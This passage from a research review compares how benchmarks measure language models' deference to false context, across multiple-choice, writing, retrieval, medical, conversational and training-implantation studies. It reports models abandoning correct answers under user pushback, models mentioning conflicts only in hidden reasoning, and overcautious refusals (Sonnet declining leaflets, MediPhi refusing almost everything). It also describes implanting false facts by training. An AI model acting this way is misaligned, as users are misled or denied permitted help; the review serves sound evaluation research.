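The two columns use different scales, so only the ranks are comparable. Across all the models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.909, but most of that comes from the gap between strong models and very weak ones. Among the seven models with the best written answers, the correlation is about -0.4. The two-choice test therefore separated good models from poor ones but did not predict how the best models ranked on written answers.

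Some of the disagreement may come from the graders. Grades from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of only 0.43, even after repeated grades were averaged. The formats also test different skills, since recognizing the better of two answers differs from writing one. The trap is in the question, so these results don't show how the models would treat a document containing false information.

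Average scores can be similar in two formats even when many individual answers change. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases in both formats, giving 42 pairs of verdicts. The models passed 8 of the 42 in multiple choice and 12 in free response, but 16 verdicts (38.1%) changed. Ten went from fail to pass when the options were removed, and six went the other way. Six of those ten came from a single case about the cervical spine, and some verdicts might have changed even if the researchers had repeated the same format. The exact percentage therefore means little, but a model's result on one item in one format is a poor predictor of its result in the other.

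### False documents in writing tasks

Luo and colleagues came closest to a direct test with false documents, using them first in multiple-choice questions and then in realistic writing tasks. A language model wrote false documents, ranging from a social-media post to a scientific article, for each of 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that the tested models could already answer. In the writing tasks, a user supplies the document and asks for help with, for example, a personal blog or an official leaflet.

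In the multiple-choice setting, the researchers scored which option the model chose. In the writing tasks, they scored whether the model did the task, flagged the false claim and corrected it. The two settings therefore share no single adoption rate that can be compared, but some patterns appear in both. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their correct answers most often in multiple choice and flagged the conflict most often in the writing tasks. Plausibility also mattered in both settings. In the writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

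The two leading models resisted false claims in different ways, which a multiple-choice answer can't show. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim. Sonnet refused more often, especially when the text was for an official purpose, and was less likely to flag the problem when it complied. A user who asks Sonnet for a leaflet may therefore get none, or one that still contains the error.

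In the multiple-choice test, some models mentioned a conflict but still chose the document's answer, most noticeably Gemini and Qwen. Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many products hide, than in the justification meant for the user. Training a model to notice false claims would do little for users if the model doesn't point out those claims in its reply.

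Suzgun and colleagues also found that noticing a problem more often did not always mean answering more accurately. When they gave chatbots questions with a subtle false premise, the one that caught the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy. The most accurate chatbot caught only 59% but made up the difference by finding better sources.

A stricter comparison would give a model the same question and the same false document twice, once asking for an option letter and once for a written answer, with a no-context baseline for each format. Lai and Huang have shown that models adopt false answers in free text, so the effect does not require answer options, but their benchmark has no multiple-choice version for comparison.

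The main obstacle is grading written answers, which is partly why *Task Matters* uses multiple choice. Sun and colleagues, who wrote that paper, compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human annotators on 50 written answers. Agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the task was to answer from a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked a faithful answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Free-text questions also have no fixed wrong options. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports how often three small models gave in on multiple-choice questions but gives no such rate for its free-text questions, for which a model generates the wrong answer.

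### Answers drawn from retrieved passages

In products that search for documents, a false passage usually appears alongside other passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this situation with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and 532 questions. Each question came with five passages, of which one supported a wrong answer and four contained no answer. For example, when the question asked who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the false passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The models could give a short written answer or abstain.

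When they answered, 59.6% of their 2,350 answers repeated the planted one, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. These figures leave out abstentions. Three models, 532 questions and five sets of instructions make 7,980 cases, so the models answered 29% of the time and repeated the planted answer in about 18% of all cases:

```
share of all cases = 0.596 x 2,350 / 7,980 = 17.6%
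```

A multiple-choice test can't record the many wrong answers it doesn't list. A model that would otherwise have named a singer who isn't listed has to choose the target, a distractor or abstention, and the adoption rate depends on which it picks.

The result is weak evidence about whether models defer by giving up an answer they know, because they got only 12.0% of these questions right without any passages, and the basic prompts told them to answer from the context alone. It is better evidence about whether they abstain. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked an answer, but 41.6% when one passage was misleading. The misleading passage did contain enough information to answer, so the instruction did not require them to abstain.

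Setiawan also tried having models abstain when their answer conflicted with the one they gave unaided. This cut the share of misleading cases they answered to 13.3%. But with good passages, the models abstained on about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

Real search results often contradict each other even when no one has planted a falsehood. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each, and found explicit contradictions for 57.2% of them. Their benchmark, ConfRAG, scores whether a model groups the competing answers, covers all of them and gives the reasons behind each, rather than whether it picks the one right answer. The researchers report substantial gaps in performance even for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

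How often such conflicts occur depends heavily on the questions. Setiawan cites an earlier estimate by Liu and colleagues that about 25% of retrieved contexts contain conflicting information. A benchmark that gives the model one false passage and has it answer with a single letter tests only part of what a search assistant has to do. A model could score well by always keeping its own answer and still be bad at explaining why two websites disagree.

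### Medical notes and social media

In a *Lancet Digital Health* study, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on false medical claims in more than 3.4 million prompts. The press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, instead gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital discharge notes but only 8.9% of those in social-media posts. In one note, the false advice was to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed esophagus.

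*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* counts a claim as "accepted" if the model failed to flag it. The basic prompt asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated information and to reply in a fixed format. This is close to a forced choice, and it doesn't measure how often a model would repeat the claim to a patient. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note gives no hint that anything in it may be wrong, so models might miss even more errors. But they might also leave a false claim out of the summary.

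The test doesn't establish that models trust clinical language more than forum posts, because the notes and posts contained different claims. Physicians invented the recommendations in the notes, while the posts contained rumors already in circulation, which the models may have seen debunked in training. Putting the same claim in a note and in a post would separate the effect of the style from the effect of the claim. Luo and colleagues also point out that the study did not check whether each model knew the facts that the false text contradicted, so the models may have accepted some claims because they didn't know the facts.

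The medical model MediPhi accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the claims while still giving usable answers.

### Conversations

A benchmark item usually presents the false claim once, whereas a user can keep arguing, as in the 2023 Farm study. In the more recent *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, all three models abandoned more correct answers when a user pressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options.

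But part of a conversation's effect on a model's answers has nothing to do with the false claim. The researchers also tried pushback with no content, which serves as a control in a conversation, as filler text does in a single prompt. This pushback changed only 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 10.7% of Mistral 7B's, but 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's, more than the 32.8% that changed when the user stated a wrong opinion. Without this control, a conversational test of Llama would mostly measure how it reacts to any objection.

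The timing of the false claim also differs. Shapira and colleagues put the claim in the first prompt in one version, and in another they use it to challenge the model after it has answered correctly. In the second version, the context also includes the model's own correct answer, which contradicts the claim. A deference rate from a single prompt therefore can't simply be used as the rate for a conversation, and there is no reason to expect the two to differ in the same direction for every model.

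### Tasks that need stored knowledge

The same false passage can be harmless in one task and ruinous in another. Sun and colleagues held the underlying facts constant and changed what the model had to do with them. When the task was only to copy out a sentence, a conflict with stored knowledge made little difference. When the model had to answer from stored knowledge and ignore the passage, GPT-5.2's accuracy depended on what the passage contained:

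| Passage | Accuracy on stored-knowledge tasks |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's answer | 89.2% |
| Contradicts it implausibly | 71.8% |
| Contradicts it plausibly | 33.7% |

GPT-5.2 also relied on its own knowledge when it was supposed to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy on that task was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. The source it was supposed to ignore influenced its answers in both kinds of task, so it did not consistently favor either the passage or its own knowledge.

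The 33.7% needs careful interpretation. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, and Sun and colleagues scored these tasks against the answer the model had consistently given beforehand, so some of the switches to a plausible answer may have been defensible. The plausible contradictions were also real alternative answers with their original passages, while a language model rewrote passages to make the implausible ones, so the two kinds of passage differ in more than plausibility.

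A benchmark score is more useful when the benchmark's questions resemble the task the model will be used for. A high adoption rate on questions like the planet item is of little help in predicting how a tool that only extracts quotations will behave. It is more relevant to a medical or legal assistant that has to combine a supplied file with information from its training.

### Choosing an option and believing it

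A model that switches to the target does not necessarily believe it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to report which code word belonged to an item after a message supplied the wrong one. The paper states that adopting the false code is a measure of output, not direct evidence of belief. The codes were arbitrary, so the model had no earlier belief to give up.

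Slocum and colleagues tried to measure belief more directly. Their models usually used false facts from the prompt in later tasks. For example, when the prompt claimed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, one task was to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out.

When the researchers asked models to critique a text containing the false fact, or had another model argue against it, models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on false documents mostly kept it. This suggests that a follow-up question could undo many answers on a false-context benchmark. To test this, researchers could ask a model that chooses Saturn to check the passage for errors, and count how often it returns to Jupiter.

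Evidence from the models' internal activity is less clear. Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that predict from this activity whether a model represents a statement as true. Standard probes classified the false facts as true after both prompting and training. More demanding probes, trained on implanted facts as well as ordinary ones, still identified most of the false facts.

A false belief can do a lot of damage even if it is shallow, meaning that the model would withdraw it when challenged. If the model uses a false oven temperature to work out a bakery's budget, the owner gets a wrong figure and has no reason to challenge it.

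### From an answer to a decision

A false answer to a direct question also doesn't reveal how much a later decision will change. The best measurements of this gap concern false training data, not false context. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched copies on the true versions. They then had the models take part in a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cards. The program asks seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The results for four of the models were:

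| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | False card picked after true training | False card picked after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

All eight models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time in the direct test, while their false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's questions overlap enough for the program to correct any single wrong answer, but this explains only part of the gap. On individual questions that separated the true capital from the false one, Qwen2.5 0.5B leaned toward the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after true training.

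Counting only choices of the false card also understates the harm. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%. This drop was much larger than the 10-point rise in false choices because a mixture of true and false answers often led the program to a third city.

The direct test could also miss an effect that appeared in the decision. With half as many false statements in training, Qwen2.5 0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true card to the false one. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar effect with real misinformation. They trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, although police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers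 about the fires, including some that no longer gave the inflated number, so a multiple-choice question about the number would have made the model appear partly corrected.

None of these percentages can be used to convert a false-context score into a rate of bad decisions. A false document stays in the prompt while the model works, so it could influence a decision more than a fact learned in training would, and the bakery estimates show that facts in the prompt can carry through several steps. Measuring the gap for false context would require both a version of the game with the false statement in the prompt and a direct question about the same capital.
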